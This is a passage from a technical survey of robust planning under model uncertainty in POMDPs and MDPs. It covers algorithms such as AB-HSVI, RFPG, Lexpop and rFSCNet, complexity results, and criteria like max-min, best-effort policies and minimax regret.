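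*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent facing n models can achieve the best guaranteed return by mixing at most n deterministic policies. Each policy's returns in the n models form a point with n coordinates, and mixing policies averages their points, so the bound follows from Carathéodory's theorem. The policies in the mixture need not be optimal in any of the models. In one of the paper's examples, an even mixture of two actions that are each optimal in one model guarantees 0.5, while an even mixture of two other actions, optimal in neither, guarantees 0.75.

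### Searching over weightings

For a fixed weighting w, the list of models becomes one ordinary POMDP. Its states are pairs (s, i) of an original state and a model. Chance draws i at the start with probability wᵢ, and i then stays the same and hidden. In a multi-environment MDP the agent sees s, so its belief concerns only the model:

b′(i) = c · b(i) · Pᵢ(s, a, s′),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the original card game, a player who starts out 75 percent confident that card 2 is in the majority becomes 86 percent confident after drawing card 2, and 60 percent confident after drawing card 1.

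A particular draw can thus leave the player less sure, but on average uncertainty about a fixed model never grows. Bordais and Raskin use this to approximate the best probability of reaching a target in a multi-environment MDP, which no algorithm can do for POMDPs in general. Their algorithm drops a model from the list when its probability falls to nearly zero, which changes the value by no more than that probability. When one model remains, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Small changes to the prior have equally small effects on the value, so trying a fine grid of priors also approximates the worst-case value.

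A grid becomes impractical when there are many models, since ten models with weights in steps of 0.01 already give more than four trillion priors. Bovy and colleagues' 2025 paper instead moves toward the least favourable prior step by step. The algorithm, called AB-HSVI, keeps a collection of deterministic policies and repeats the following steps:

1. A linear program finds the weighting under which the best policy in the collection does worst. It minimises v subject to Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(π) ≤ v for every policy π in the collection.
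2. Heuristic search value iteration, a standard POMDP algorithm, looks for better policies under this weighting. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value and explores where they are furthest apart.
3. If the bounds at the new worst weighting are close enough, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it searches again from there.

The dual of the linear program gives the probabilities with which the agent should mix the policies. In the game with decks A and B, suppose the collection starts with "always guess A" and "always guess B". The worst weighting puts 1/2 on each deck, and both policies win half the time under it. The search then finds "follow the draw", which wins with probability 0.71 under that weighting. After this policy is added, the worst weighting becomes 9/13, and the algorithm stops because no policy wins with probability above 9/13 under it.

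Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on a bird conservation problem and on RockSample, in which a rover collects rocks on a grid and the models differ in which rocks are good. The robust policies achieved nearly as much reward as the optimal policies for the individual models, and far more than the worst-case reward of a policy optimised for the wrong model. The main drawback was computation time. On a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock, solving the robust problem took about twice as long as solving all the individual models when there were two models, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four. Uncertain observations were usually easier to handle than uncertain transitions.

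Brice and colleagues developed a faster exact method for finite horizons. It works backwards from the last step and computes, for each situation the agent could be in, the vectors of returns that deterministic policies can achieve across the models. It discards any vector that another matches or beats in every model. On a robot navigation problem with 48 states, two models and a horizon of two steps, this took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for AB-HSVI. It also solved a RockSample problem with 574 states and 35 models in 13 minutes, while AB-HSVI did not finish within the one-hour limit. However, the longest horizon it solved in the reported problems was seven steps. AB-HSVI was designed for discounted infinite-horizon problems, so this comparison does not show which method is better on those.

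### How hard the problem is

These running times fit the theoretical results in the table, which show how hard it is to decide whether a policy can guarantee a given return over a finite horizon. The results come from Brice and colleagues and from *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026).

| Problem | One known model | A list of models |
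|---|---|---|
| MDP | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP without observations ("blind") | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| POMDP with deterministic transitions and observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| General POMDP | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General POMDP, policies with limited memory | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory, but that is not enough to store a full policy, which must specify an action for every possible history. Brice and colleagues' algorithm therefore builds the policy one branch at a time and, after completing each branch, keeps only its return in each model. A version that needs little memory would be far too slow to use, and their faster method can need exponential memory. In practice, exact planning is limited to short horizons or small problems, and longer horizons increase the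 running time more than extra states or models do.

A finite list of candidate models moves an MDP into a harder complexity class, because the unknown model acts as a hidden state, but it does not do so for a general POMDP. Much of the difficulty comes from the model staying fixed. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, note that even averaging over fixed models with known weights is NP-hard, whereas dynamic programming is efficient if a new model is drawn at random in every period.

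Blind MDPs stay NP-complete because combining several of them under a prior gives another blind MDP. A deterministic policy for a blind MDP is a sequence of actions, so n sequences and their probabilities describe an optimal robust policy. This description is short enough to check quickly, and planners can use existing solvers for NP-complete problems. The same holds for deterministic POMDPs, except that their policies are small trees instead of sequences.

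A mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP, because it has a hidden state: which MDP is the true one. Robust planning against a finite list of MDPs is PSPACE-complete even if the MDPs have identical transitions and differ only in how their observations label the states. Some sensor problems are easier. Suppose a sensor reveals the state with the same probability in every state and otherwise shows nothing, and the models differ only in this probability. The planner can then plan for the least reliable sensor alone, because more frequent readings never lower the achievable return.

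### Why limited memory makes randomising harder

The last row of the table covers policies that use only the current time, the latest observation and a fixed number of memory states. The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE.

An example shows where the polynomials come from. An agent without observations takes two actions in a row, each a or b. The reward is 1 for playing a twice in model 1 or b twice in model 2, and 0 otherwise. An agent with memory can toss one coin and play either a twice or b twice, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. An agent that cannot remember the toss must randomise separately at each step. If it plays a with probability x at the first step and y at the second, its expected reward is xy in model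 1 and (1 − x)(1 − y) in model 2. The most it can guarantee is 1/4, by setting both probabilities to 1/2.

With one known model, an optimal policy with limited memory need not randomise, so a planner can search through finitely many policies. When there is a list of candidate models, the planner must choose probabilities that are multiplied together. The best probabilities may be irrational numbers, and methods that improve them gradually can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

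More memory can make planning easier. In a blind MDP with n models, n memory states are enough to record which action sequence the agent has drawn, and the problem is then only NP-complete. Bovy and colleagues (2026) prove that this threshold is sharp, since for any constant c < 1 the problem is ∃ℝ-complete if the number of memory states may be as low as cn. In general POMDPs, n memory states do not have this effect, because the agent may need them all to remember its observations.

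### Lists too long to enumerate

Combining a few uncertain features, such as the positions of several obstacles, can produce thousands of models. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such cases in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. A hidden-model POMDP is a multi-environment POMDP whose models share one observation function.

In the introductory example, an agent must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It cannot see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and the wind sometimes pushes it south. Each policy optimised for a single obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in some other model. The robust policy has two memory states, which the agent uses to work out where the obstacle is. Its worst-case penalty corresponds to a collision probability of at most 2 percent.

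The method, robust finite-memory policy gradients (RFPG), adjusts a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a fixed number of memory states that it updates after each observation. Both the actions and the memory updates can be random. RFPG repeats three steps until time runs out:

1. Find the model in which the current controller has the lowest return.
2. If this return is the highest worst-case value so far, save the controller.
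3. Take ten gradient steps that improve the controller's return in that model.

For step 1, RFPG merges the transitions that many models share, so the verification tool PAYNT can find the worst model without checking each one separately. Step 3 can lower the return in other models, so the worst-case value may fall from one round to the next, and the final controller may not be the best possible. But RFPG computes the controller's worst-case value from the models rather than estimating it from simulations.

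Galesloot and colleagues compared RFPG with four baselines on six benchmarks, allowing an hour for each run. Two baselines solved the models individually and kept the most robust of the resulting policies. The other two solved a single POMDP that gave every model equal weight. The baselines could not handle the full lists, so they were trained on ten models. The table shows worst-case performance over the full list, relative to RFPG trained on all the models.

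| Benchmark | Models | Best baseline | RFPG trained on ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

RFPG has a clear advantage on the three longest lists, for reasons that differ, as the last column shows. On DPM, RFPG far outperformed the baselines even when it trained on the same ten models. On Rover and Obstacles (8,5), most of its advantage came from using the whole list. On Avoid, training on ten models worked better than training on all 1,600, so RFPG can stop well short of the optimum. Choosing the training model at random instead of finding the worst one worked almost as well on Network but much worse on DPM.

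RFPG's gradient steps involve every state of the model, which makes them slow for large models. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with learning from simulations. Its method, Lexpop, trains a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, on a growing collection of models. It then builds a small finite-state controller that imitates the network, and PAYNT finds the worst model for this controller. Lexpop adds that model to the collection and resumes training. Because earlier models stay in the collection, the network keeps training on them, whereas each RFPG update uses only one model.

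The next table compares typical worst-case values from ten one-hour runs of each method. Higher values are better. The Lexpop results are for the version that extracts the controller with a second neural network.

| Benchmark | States per model | Models | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
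| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

RFPG did better on the two smallest models and Lexpop on the larger ones. The gaps on the last two benchmarks are partly because Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG to a single memory state there to make its gradient steps feasible. Lexpop's small controller can perform worse than the network it imitates. On a large version of Avoid, this loss in performance grew as the network improved. An imitation that wasn't restricted to a few memory states matched the network, so the restriction caused the loss.

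Neither method shows how far its controller is from the best possible policy, but a planner can use the minimax identity to bound the gap. The Bayes-optimal value under any prior is at least as high as the best worst-case value, so an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value for even one prior also limits what any policy can guarantee. This bound tends to be tighter when the prior is closer to the least favourable one.

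## Computing robust controllers with limited memory

In most uncertain POMDPs the probabilities can lie anywhere in an interval, so there are infinitely many plausible models. The planner cannot add the model to the state, as it can when there are finitely many. The agent also cannot track a single belief, because updating a belief requires probabilities the agent does not know. Most recent algorithms therefore search for a finite-state controller, which the agent can run without knowing any probabilities.

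A controller has a set of memory nodes, a starting node, and rules for choosing actions and changing nodes. In node n, after observation z, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and then moves to node η(n, z). In some versions, the move is random or also depends on the action. Having few nodes keeps the table of rules small. One benchmark below has 37 possible observations, so a controller with nine nodes needs rules for 333 combinations of node and observation. A policy that used the full history would need rules for about 69 million sequences of five observations.

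Limiting the controller's memory can lower the return, since the best policy may need more memory than any finite controller has. Even with a known model, finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard. But the problem is harder still without the limit, because no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a given value over an infinite horizon. With a finite controller, the planner can also compute a guaranteed return.

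### What a fixed controller guarantees

With the controller fixed, the agent has no decisions left to make. If the planner pairs every state s with every memory node n, the pairs form a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are uncertain, which researchers call a robust Markov chain. Suppose that each state s determines its observation z, and let n′ = η(n, z) be the next node. The controller's worst-case values then satisfy

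V(s, n) = Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, n′)].

This is the robust Bellman equation with the controller's action probabilities in place of the maximum. The planner can solve it by value iteration, using the same inner minimisation as for robust MDPs. A problem with 13,552 states and a nine-node controller gives 121,968 state-node pairs, which value iteration can easily handle. A recurrent neural network can also serve as a policy with memory, but its memory is a vector of real numbers, so the chain would have infinitely many states. Simulation can estimate the network's performance in one model, but not its worst-case performance over all the models.

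In the equation, nature picks a separate distribution for each memory node, as if it could see the controller's memory. This can lower the controller's worst-case value, as in the following example. A robot sees a red or a blue light, each with probability 1/2, and then enters a dark hallway. From there it drifts into the left room with some probability q between 0.3 and 0.7, and into the right room otherwise. It receives a reward of 1 for naming its room correctly. Its controller stores the colour and answers "left" after red and "right" after blue.

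Nature picks q = 0.3 for the pair (hallway, red) and q = 0.7 for (hallway, blue), so the equation gives a value of 0.3. If the floor's slope does not depend on the colour of the light, the same q applies to both pairs, and the robot is right with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = 0.5.

The computed value is therefore a lower bound, as *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) proves for (s,a)-rectangular sets. A nature that must make the same choice at every memory node has fewer options than one that can choose differently at each, so it cannot do more harm. The same reasoning applies to a nature that cannot see the state or must keep its first choice. The bound is exact if nature sees the state and all the agent's observations and can choose again at every step, because it can then infer the current node. The paper also shows that nature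 gains nothing in the robust Markov chain by changing its choices over time, as with a fixed policy in a robust MDP.

### Optimising the controller directly

One way to find a good controller is to treat its probabilities as unknowns in an optimisation problem. Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020) did this for memoryless policies in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) added memory and made the problem exponentially smaller in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*. They first build the pairs of states and memory nodes. A controller for the original problem is then a memoryless policy on these pairs, so the optimiser only has to handle memoryless policies.

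The unknowns are the probability σ(a) of each action after each observation and the value v of each state. States with the same observation must share the same σ. The planner maximises the value of the starting state, subject to the condition that no state's value exceeds the policy's return from that state in any plausible model. The problem is not convex because this condition multiplies action probabilities by values, and both are unknown. The condition must also hold for every distribution in an interval set, which means infinitely many constraints.

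Dualisation removes the infinity. Let x(s′) be the worth of landing in s′, and suppose that the probability of s′ lies between ℓ(s′) and u(s′). The requirement that v ≤ Σ p(s′)x(s′) for every permitted p holds exactly when there are a number λ and non-negative numbers α(s′) and β(s′) with

x(s′) = λ + α(s′) − β(s′) for every s′, and v ≤ λ + Σ [ℓ(s′)α(s′) − u(s′)β(s′)].

Here λ is a reference level, and α and β measure how far each next state's value lies above or below it. The right-hand side weights states above λ by their lowest probability and states below λ by their highest, so it never exceeds the true average. In the earlier example, the next states are worth 10, 4 and 0, with probability intervals [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.3]. With λ = 4, the bound is 4 + 0.5 · 6 − 0.3 · 4 = 5.8, the same worst case that the greedy procedure found.

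The new constraints are linear and finite in number. Cubuktepe and colleagues first split the states so that each involves either a choice of action or uncertain probabilities, but not both. This separates the uncertain probabilities from the policy's probabilities, which makes the dualisation exact. The 2020 method by Suilen and colleagues used an exponentially larger encoding but only approximated this problem.

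The products of action probabilities and values remain. Around a current guess (ŷ, ẑ), the planner replaces each product yz with the linear expression ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ, whose error is (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ). If the current action probability is 0.5 and the value is 10, then moving to 0.6 and 12 gives an approximate product of 7 instead of 7.2. The approximation is good only near the guess, so the algorithm takes limited steps and repeats:

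1. Compute the current policy's worst-case value in the uncertain Markov chain.
2. If the value reaches the required threshold, stop. If it has improved, accept the policy and allow larger steps. Otherwise, return to the last accepted policy and allow only smaller steps.
3. Linearise the products around the accepted policy and solve the resulting linear program for a new policy. Then go back to step 1.

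The linearised constraints can contradict one another, so the program allows violations but penalises them heavily. Neither these violations nor the linearisation error can invalidate the guarantee, because step 1 evaluates every policy on the original problem. The algorithm also stops when the permitted steps become tiny. By then it has usually reached a local optimum, and a different starting policy might lead to a better one.

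Cubuktepe and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft that moves among 36 orbits and must avoid other objects. Switching orbits and locating the objects each succeed with a probability between 0.50 and 0.95. Adding five memory nodes increased the model from 36,048 states to 349,480. In an example flight, the controller without memory switched orbits 17 times, while the one with five nodes switched 4 times, and its average flight was half as long. Under the worst-case probabilities, policies computed for the nominal model raised the probability of a close encounter by up to 60 percentage points. The robust policies took roughly ten times as long to compute.

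The second test was a model with 476,009 states of an aircraft that must avoid an intruder. The probability that the pilot responds lay between 0.70 and 0.90, and the intruder's behaviour was uncertain within a wide, medium or narrow interval. The paper reports success probabilities of 0.997 for the wide interval, 0.976 for the medium and 0.76 for the narrow. A policy that guarantees 0.997 over the wide interval guarantees at least as much over the narrow one, so either the order is a mistake or the solver did badly on the narrow interval. If the figures are reversed, the robust policy for the wide interval guarantees 0.76. The policy computed for the narrow interval achieved only 0.55 on the wide one.

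The 2020 method ran out of computer memory on all of these models except the basic spacecraft, where it did slightly better than the new method. The two were comparable on aircraft models with 18,718 states. The new method's main advance at the time was therefore that it could handle larger models, which made it possible to add memory to the controller.

### Pessimistic iterative planning

The optimisation method needs the number of memory nodes in advance, and more nodes mean more unknowns. Galesloot and colleagues instead let a neural network learn what to remember. Their framework, pessimistic iterative planning, alternates between finding a controller for one POMDP from the uncertainty set and finding a POMDP that is bad for that controller. Robust finite-memory policy gradients, described above for lists of models, follow a similar pattern. The version for interval sets, rFSCNet, works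 as follows:

1. Start with a POMDP from the uncertainty set. Compute a quick approximate policy for it and record what the policy does in 256 simulated runs of up to 200 steps.
2. Train a recurrent neural network to choose the same actions after the same histories.
3. Group the network's internal memory vectors into a few clusters. Each cluster becomes a memory node, and the network supplies the controller's actions and memory updates.
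4. Compute the controller's worst-case value with the robust Markov chain, and save the controller if it is the best so far.
5. Find a single POMDP in the set that is bad for this controller, and return to step 1 with it.

In step 1, the approximate policy evaluates each action by averaging the values the action would have if the state were visible, weighted by the current belief. This method, QMDP, is fast but assumes that all uncertainty about the state will vanish after one step, so it assigns no benefit to an action that only gathers information.

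Step 5 is also approximate. The worst case from step 4 may use different probabilities for different memory nodes, but an ordinary POMDP has only one distribution for each state and action. A linear program therefore picks the distribution that is worst when summed over the nodes, regardless of how often the agent uses each one. In the hallway example, the effects of q at the two nodes cancel out, so every q gives the same sum.

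The loop is not guaranteed to converge. In the card game with decks A and B, for example, the best policy for deck A is always to guess A, and deck B is the worst deck for that policy. The best policy for deck B is always to guess B, and deck A is the worst deck for that one. A planner that found an exact best reply each time could alternate forever between these two policies, which guarantee nothing, although a mixture guarantees 9/13. rFSCNet keeps training the same network, which may reduce this alternation, but whether a method of this kind can have a convergence guarantee is an open question. Step 4 still gives a valid bound for every saved controller.

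Galesloot and colleagues compared rFSCNet with the method of Cubuktepe and colleagues on an aircraft problem and three grid worlds with moving adversaries. The table gives the worst-case expected cost of reaching the goal, so lower is better. rFSCNet could use up to nine nodes, and its figures are medians over 20 runs. The last row shows the lowest worst-case cost achievable if the agent could see the state, which no controller can beat.

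| Method | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, 3 nodes | 116.0 | 20.1 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Optimisation, 9 nodes | 116.6 | 29.5 | 39.8 | 101.1 |
| rFSCNet | 103.9 | 18.3 | 38.0 | 47.8 |
| State visible | 94.2 | 18.1 | 31.2 | 17.0 |

rFSCNet was clearly better on Aircraft and Avoid. On Evade it tied with the three-node optimiser, and on Intercept it lost. In Intercept the agent has to find out where another robot is heading before it leaves the grid, and QMDP is known to be poor at gathering information. The results there also varied widely between runs, and the best of the 20 matched the optimiser's 31.6.

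A controller with nine nodes can always reproduce the behaviour of one with three, so the optimiser's worse results with more memory come from poor local optima. With 16 nodes, the optimiser's cost on Aircraft rose to 157, while rFSCNet's stayed near 103. A user of rFSCNet can therefore set a high memory limit without knowing how much memory the problem requires.

Another comparison tested whether choosing adverse models helps. Four baselines instead trained the same kind of network on either a fixed POMDP from the set or a new random one each round. On Aircraft and Intercept, rFSCNet's median was better than at least three quarters of the runs of every baseline. On Avoid, a baseline that happened to use the upper ends of the intervals did slightly better than rFSCNet, and the rest did much worse. On Evade, ignoring the uncertainty sometimes worked better.

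*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a baseline trained only on the nominal model, which takes the middle of each interval. Compared with this baseline, and with the same clustering method, training on adverse models lowered the median cost by 28 percent on Intercept and 3 percent on Aircraft, but raised it by 7 percent on Avoid and 4 percent on Evade. Because the benefit depends heavily on the problem, training on the nominal model and then computing the worst case is a quick way to check whether adverse models are needed.

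rFSCNet is also slower than the optimiser. In its most expensive configuration, it took almost three hours on Aircraft, compared with 19 minutes for the optimiser with three nodes. Most of that time went into computing worst-case values.

### Planning with beliefs

Some methods keep the belief after all, by making assumptions about nature that tell the agent which probabilities to use in the update.

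Osogami's robust point-based value iteration (2015) works backwards in time. At a given belief, it finds the action with the best worst case, assuming that nature sees the action, picks the worst probabilities for this belief and can choose again at the next step. The next belief follows from Bayes' rule with the probabilities nature picked. Because there are infinitely many beliefs, the algorithm does this calculation only for a sample. The robust value function is convex, so a plane that touches it at a sampled belief lies below it everywhere else, and the highest plane at each belief approximates the function. The agent's belief is based on nature's worst choices, which may differ from the true probabilities. According to Galesloot and colleagues, the method scales poorly to large state spaces.

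Saghafian's ambiguous POMDPs (2018) also use beliefs but change the objective. They weight the worst case by α and the best case by 1 − α, so α = 1 gives the max-min objective. Running the machine with a breakdown risk between 1 and 2 percent is worth between 33.6 and 50.3, and the buyer offers 40. An owner with this objective keeps the machine if α is below about 0.61. This approach assumes that the planner can state how much weight the worst case deserves, instead of assuming that nature is hostile.

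*Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019) instead limits nature to choosing a distribution from which the transition and observation probabilities are drawn. The distribution must respect known bounds on its moments, such as its mean. If the machine's breakdown risk is drawn independently each month and must average 1.5 percent, nature can't set it to 2 percent every month. Running the machine is then worth 40.2 in the worst case, so the owner should narrowly reject the offer.

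The agent still needs only one belief, because it learns the actual probabilities after each period. In tests on controlling an epidemic, adding noise to these probabilities barely changed the policies. The policies were more robust than those of an ordinary POMDP when the assumed distribution was wrong, and less costly than those of a robust POMDP.

Whether the agent should randomise also depends on what nature knows. Rasouli and Saghafian show that if nature has perfect information about the agent's actions, a randomised policy cannot improve on deterministic ones. An agent with little memory may have another reason to randomise. For example, a robot that cannot tell two junctions apart may circle forever if it always turns left, but will eventually get out if it turns at random. Controllers for uncertain POMDPs therefore often randomise even when nature sees every action.

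### Testing a policy that already exists

Engineers write some policies by hand and compute others for a simplified model, without using a robust planner. They then need to know how badly these policies could perform.

Krale and colleagues evaluate a policy by turning nature's search for its worst reply into an ordinary MDP. They also point out that a benchmark can be too easy, because for some uncertain POMDPs a planner can find an optimal policy by considering only a limited group of nature's policies. In the game with two signals described earlier, however, a planner that considered only a nature that fixes q in advance would choose a policy worth 62⅔ against a nature that chooses q after the signal, although 65½ is possible. Krale and colleagues built three benchmarks that require considering an expressive group of nature's policies, and their experiments confirmed that naive assumptions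 about nature fail on them.

A policy's worst-case value alone does not show whether a better policy exists. To help determine this, Krale and colleagues adapted two upper bounds from ordinary POMDPs to the robust case. The last row of the table above serves the same purpose for costs by giving a lower bound. On Aircraft, it implies that rFSCNet's median controller costs at most about 10 percent more than the best possible policy. On Intercept, the controller costs almost three times the bound, which could mean that the controller is poor or only that seeing the state would lower the cost a lot. Tighter bounds would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

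*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a sensor's accuracy can deviate from its assumed value before a policy's value drops below a required level. This avoids having to evaluate the policy within a given set of accuracies, which is useful because designers often have no reliable interval for a sensor's accuracy. Suppose a policy earns 1 for each correct diagnosis and trusts a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. If the policy must earn at least 0.7 on average, the sensor's accuracy can fall by 10 percentage points, to 70 percent.

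Let δ be the largest permitted deviation from the nominal observation probabilities. A larger δ gives nature more options, so the policy's worst-case value can only fall or stay the same. In larger problems, the algorithm can therefore search for the limit on δ by bisection. Each round computes the policy's worst-case value at the midpoint of the remaining range and discards the half that cannot contain the limit. If the range starts as 0 to 1, ten rounds narrow it to a width of less than 0.001.

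How long each round takes depends on whether the error can change, like glare on a camera, or is fixed, like a scratch on the lens. Kraske and colleagues prove that if the error may vary with the history, nature's choices need to depend only on the controller's current memory node. The worst case then comes from a Markov chain with interval probabilities, and the whole search takes polynomial time. If the error is fixed, the same unknown probability applies in every memory node, so nature's choices are no longer independent. The algorithm then uses parameter lifting, which treats the repeated probability as if it could differ between places, and tightens the resulting bound by splitting the probability's range into smaller pieces. This can take exponential time.

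These guarantees assume exact value calculations, but the implementations use close approximations and handled problems with tens of thousands of states. A tolerance computed for varying errors is also safe for fixed ones, so designers worried about a scratched lens can run the polynomial calculation first. They need the slower calculation only if the resulting tolerance is too small for their sensor.

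## Over-caution and ways to reduce it

A max-min policy is too cautious when it gives up a lot of return to guard against models that are impossible or very unlikely, or to improve the worst case only slightly.

Sometimes the uncertainty set is too large. The 100 monthly records in the earlier example gave an estimated breakdown risk of 5 percent and an interval from 1.2 to 12.8 percent. If the machine earns 1 a month until it breaks, running it is worth 16.8 according to the estimate but 7.3 in the worst case.

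The set may also let nature combine choices that cannot occur together. Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back, and completes each leg with probability 0.9 in a tailwind and 0.6 in a headwind. If the wind keeps its direction, the drone has a tailwind on one leg and a headwind on the other, so it completes the trip with probability 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54. A rectangular set lets nature choose a headwind for both legs, which lowers the worst-case probability to 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36. A planner who uses this set would prefer a sheltered route with a success probability of 0.5, although the windy route guarantees 0.54.

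Even with a perfect uncertainty set, the max-min criterion evaluates each policy only under its worst-case model. Suppose a safe action earns 5 in both of two plausible models, while a risky action earns 4.9 in the first and 100 in the second. The max-min planner picks the safe action, and would do so even if the risky one earned a million in the second model.

### What caution costs

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity*, measured how much caution reduces returns on two small problems. One was deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine, and the other was choosing drug doses for a patient whose health may decline. They let each transition probability deviate from its nominal value by up to 0.09, limited the total deviation in each state, and let nature choose the deviations separately for every state. The table scales returns so that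 the best policy for the nominal model scores 100 in that model.

| Problem | Policy | Return in the nominal model | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Nominal | 100 | 85.5 |
| Machine | Robust | 97.8 | 86.6 |
| Drug doses | Nominal | 100 | 31.5 |
| Drug doses | Robust | 89.6 | 38.7 |

For the machine, the robust policy earns 2.2 less than the nominal policy in the nominal model and only 1.1 more in the worst case. It also earned less on average over 10,000 randomly perturbed models, 95.8 compared with 97.6 for the nominal policy. For the drug doses, the robust policy does about 10 worse in the nominal model and about 7 better in the worst case, which could be worthwhile if the bad models are fairly likely.

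Goyal and Grand-Clément then tried a set that links the states by making each transition distribution a mixture, with known weights, of a few shared distributions. Nature can change only the shared distributions, so each change affects many states at once, much as a patient's genetics would. With this set, the robust policy for the machine was the same as the nominal policy, with a worst-case return of 90.0. For the drug doses, the robust policy raised the worst-case return from 35.6 to 36.6 but lowered the return in the nominal model by 7.1. The linked set is not a subset of the original one, so the differences in results are not due purely to linking the states. Still, the machine results show that the independence assumption can create an apparent need for caution.

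The effect of the uncertainty set's size depends on how favorable the true model is. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tested this on a version of the gambler's problem, in which a player repeatedly bets on a coin landing heads. Larger sets improved performance when the probability of heads was at most 0.6, but could reduce it at higher probabilities. A medium-sized set did reasonably well in both cases.

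Criteria milder than the worst case, such as a percentile of the return across models, do not break down into steps. For example, guarding against the worst 10 percent of models separately at each of two independent steps means guarding against a combination with a probability of only 1 percent. Benyamine and colleagues proved that, among criteria that depend only on the distribution of the return and satisfy mild conditions, dynamic programming works only for the worst case, the best case and the average. Less cautious planners must therefore usually either give up the Bellman equation or keep the max-min criterion and refine it.

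### Breaking ties with best-effort policies

Several policies may have the same worst-case return but perform differently in other models. Suppose a robot is in a state with no reward and can move to one with a reward of 1 per step. Action a₁ gets it there with probability ξ and action a₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is max-min optimal. But always taking a₂ is better for every other ξ.

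Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use dominance to choose among such policies. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. A policy that no other policy strictly dominates is called best-effort. Abate and colleagues prove that, for s-rectangular sets, some max-min optimal policy is always best-effort, and they find one by narrowing down the candidates:

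1. Run robust value iteration and keep all the max-min optimal policies.
2. If several remain, run value iteration on them again, with nature now choosing the best model for the agent, and keep the policies with the highest best-case return.
3. If there is still a tie, compute how fast the return rises as nature moves away from the worst case towards the best case. In every state, keep the actions with the fastest rise.
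4. If necessary, make the same comparison at the best case and keep the actions with the slowest rise there, because their return falls least as nature moves back towards the worst case.

Slopes are useful here because, when only one state's probabilities change, the return is a ratio of two linear functions of those probabilities. Its values at the two ends of a line segment and its slope at one end therefore determine it everywhere in between.

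In their experiments, a robot crossed a slippery grid and could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed probability p of slipping, while the other's probability lay between a lower value and p. Both had the same worst case, but the second was never worse and could be better. PRISM, a verification tool, chose the second in 21 to 90 percent of states, depending mainly on the order of the actions in the model. With the best-case step added, PRISM always chose the second. On a grid with 10,000 states, this step increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds. In a separate implementation for s-rectangular sets, the best-case step added about two thirds to the running time, while comparing slopes instead added less than 10 percent.

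This improvement does not lower the worst-case return, but it helps only when policies tie exactly on that return. If the worst-case returns are 5 for the safe action and 4.9 for the alternative, the safe action is the only max-min optimum and is therefore also best-effort. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, compares a policy in each model with the best policy for that model:

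regret(π, P) = max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P).

The planner chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. This reverses the choice between the safe and the risky action:

| Action | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Risky | 4.9 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

For the machine with a breakdown risk between 1 and 2 percent and a buyer offering 40, selling has a regret of 10.3 if the risk is 1 percent, and running the machine has a regret of 6.4 if the risk is 2 percent. An owner who must choose one or the other should therefore keep the machine. The owner can reduce the maximum regret to 4.0 by randomising, keeping the machine with probability 0.61 and otherwise selling it at once.

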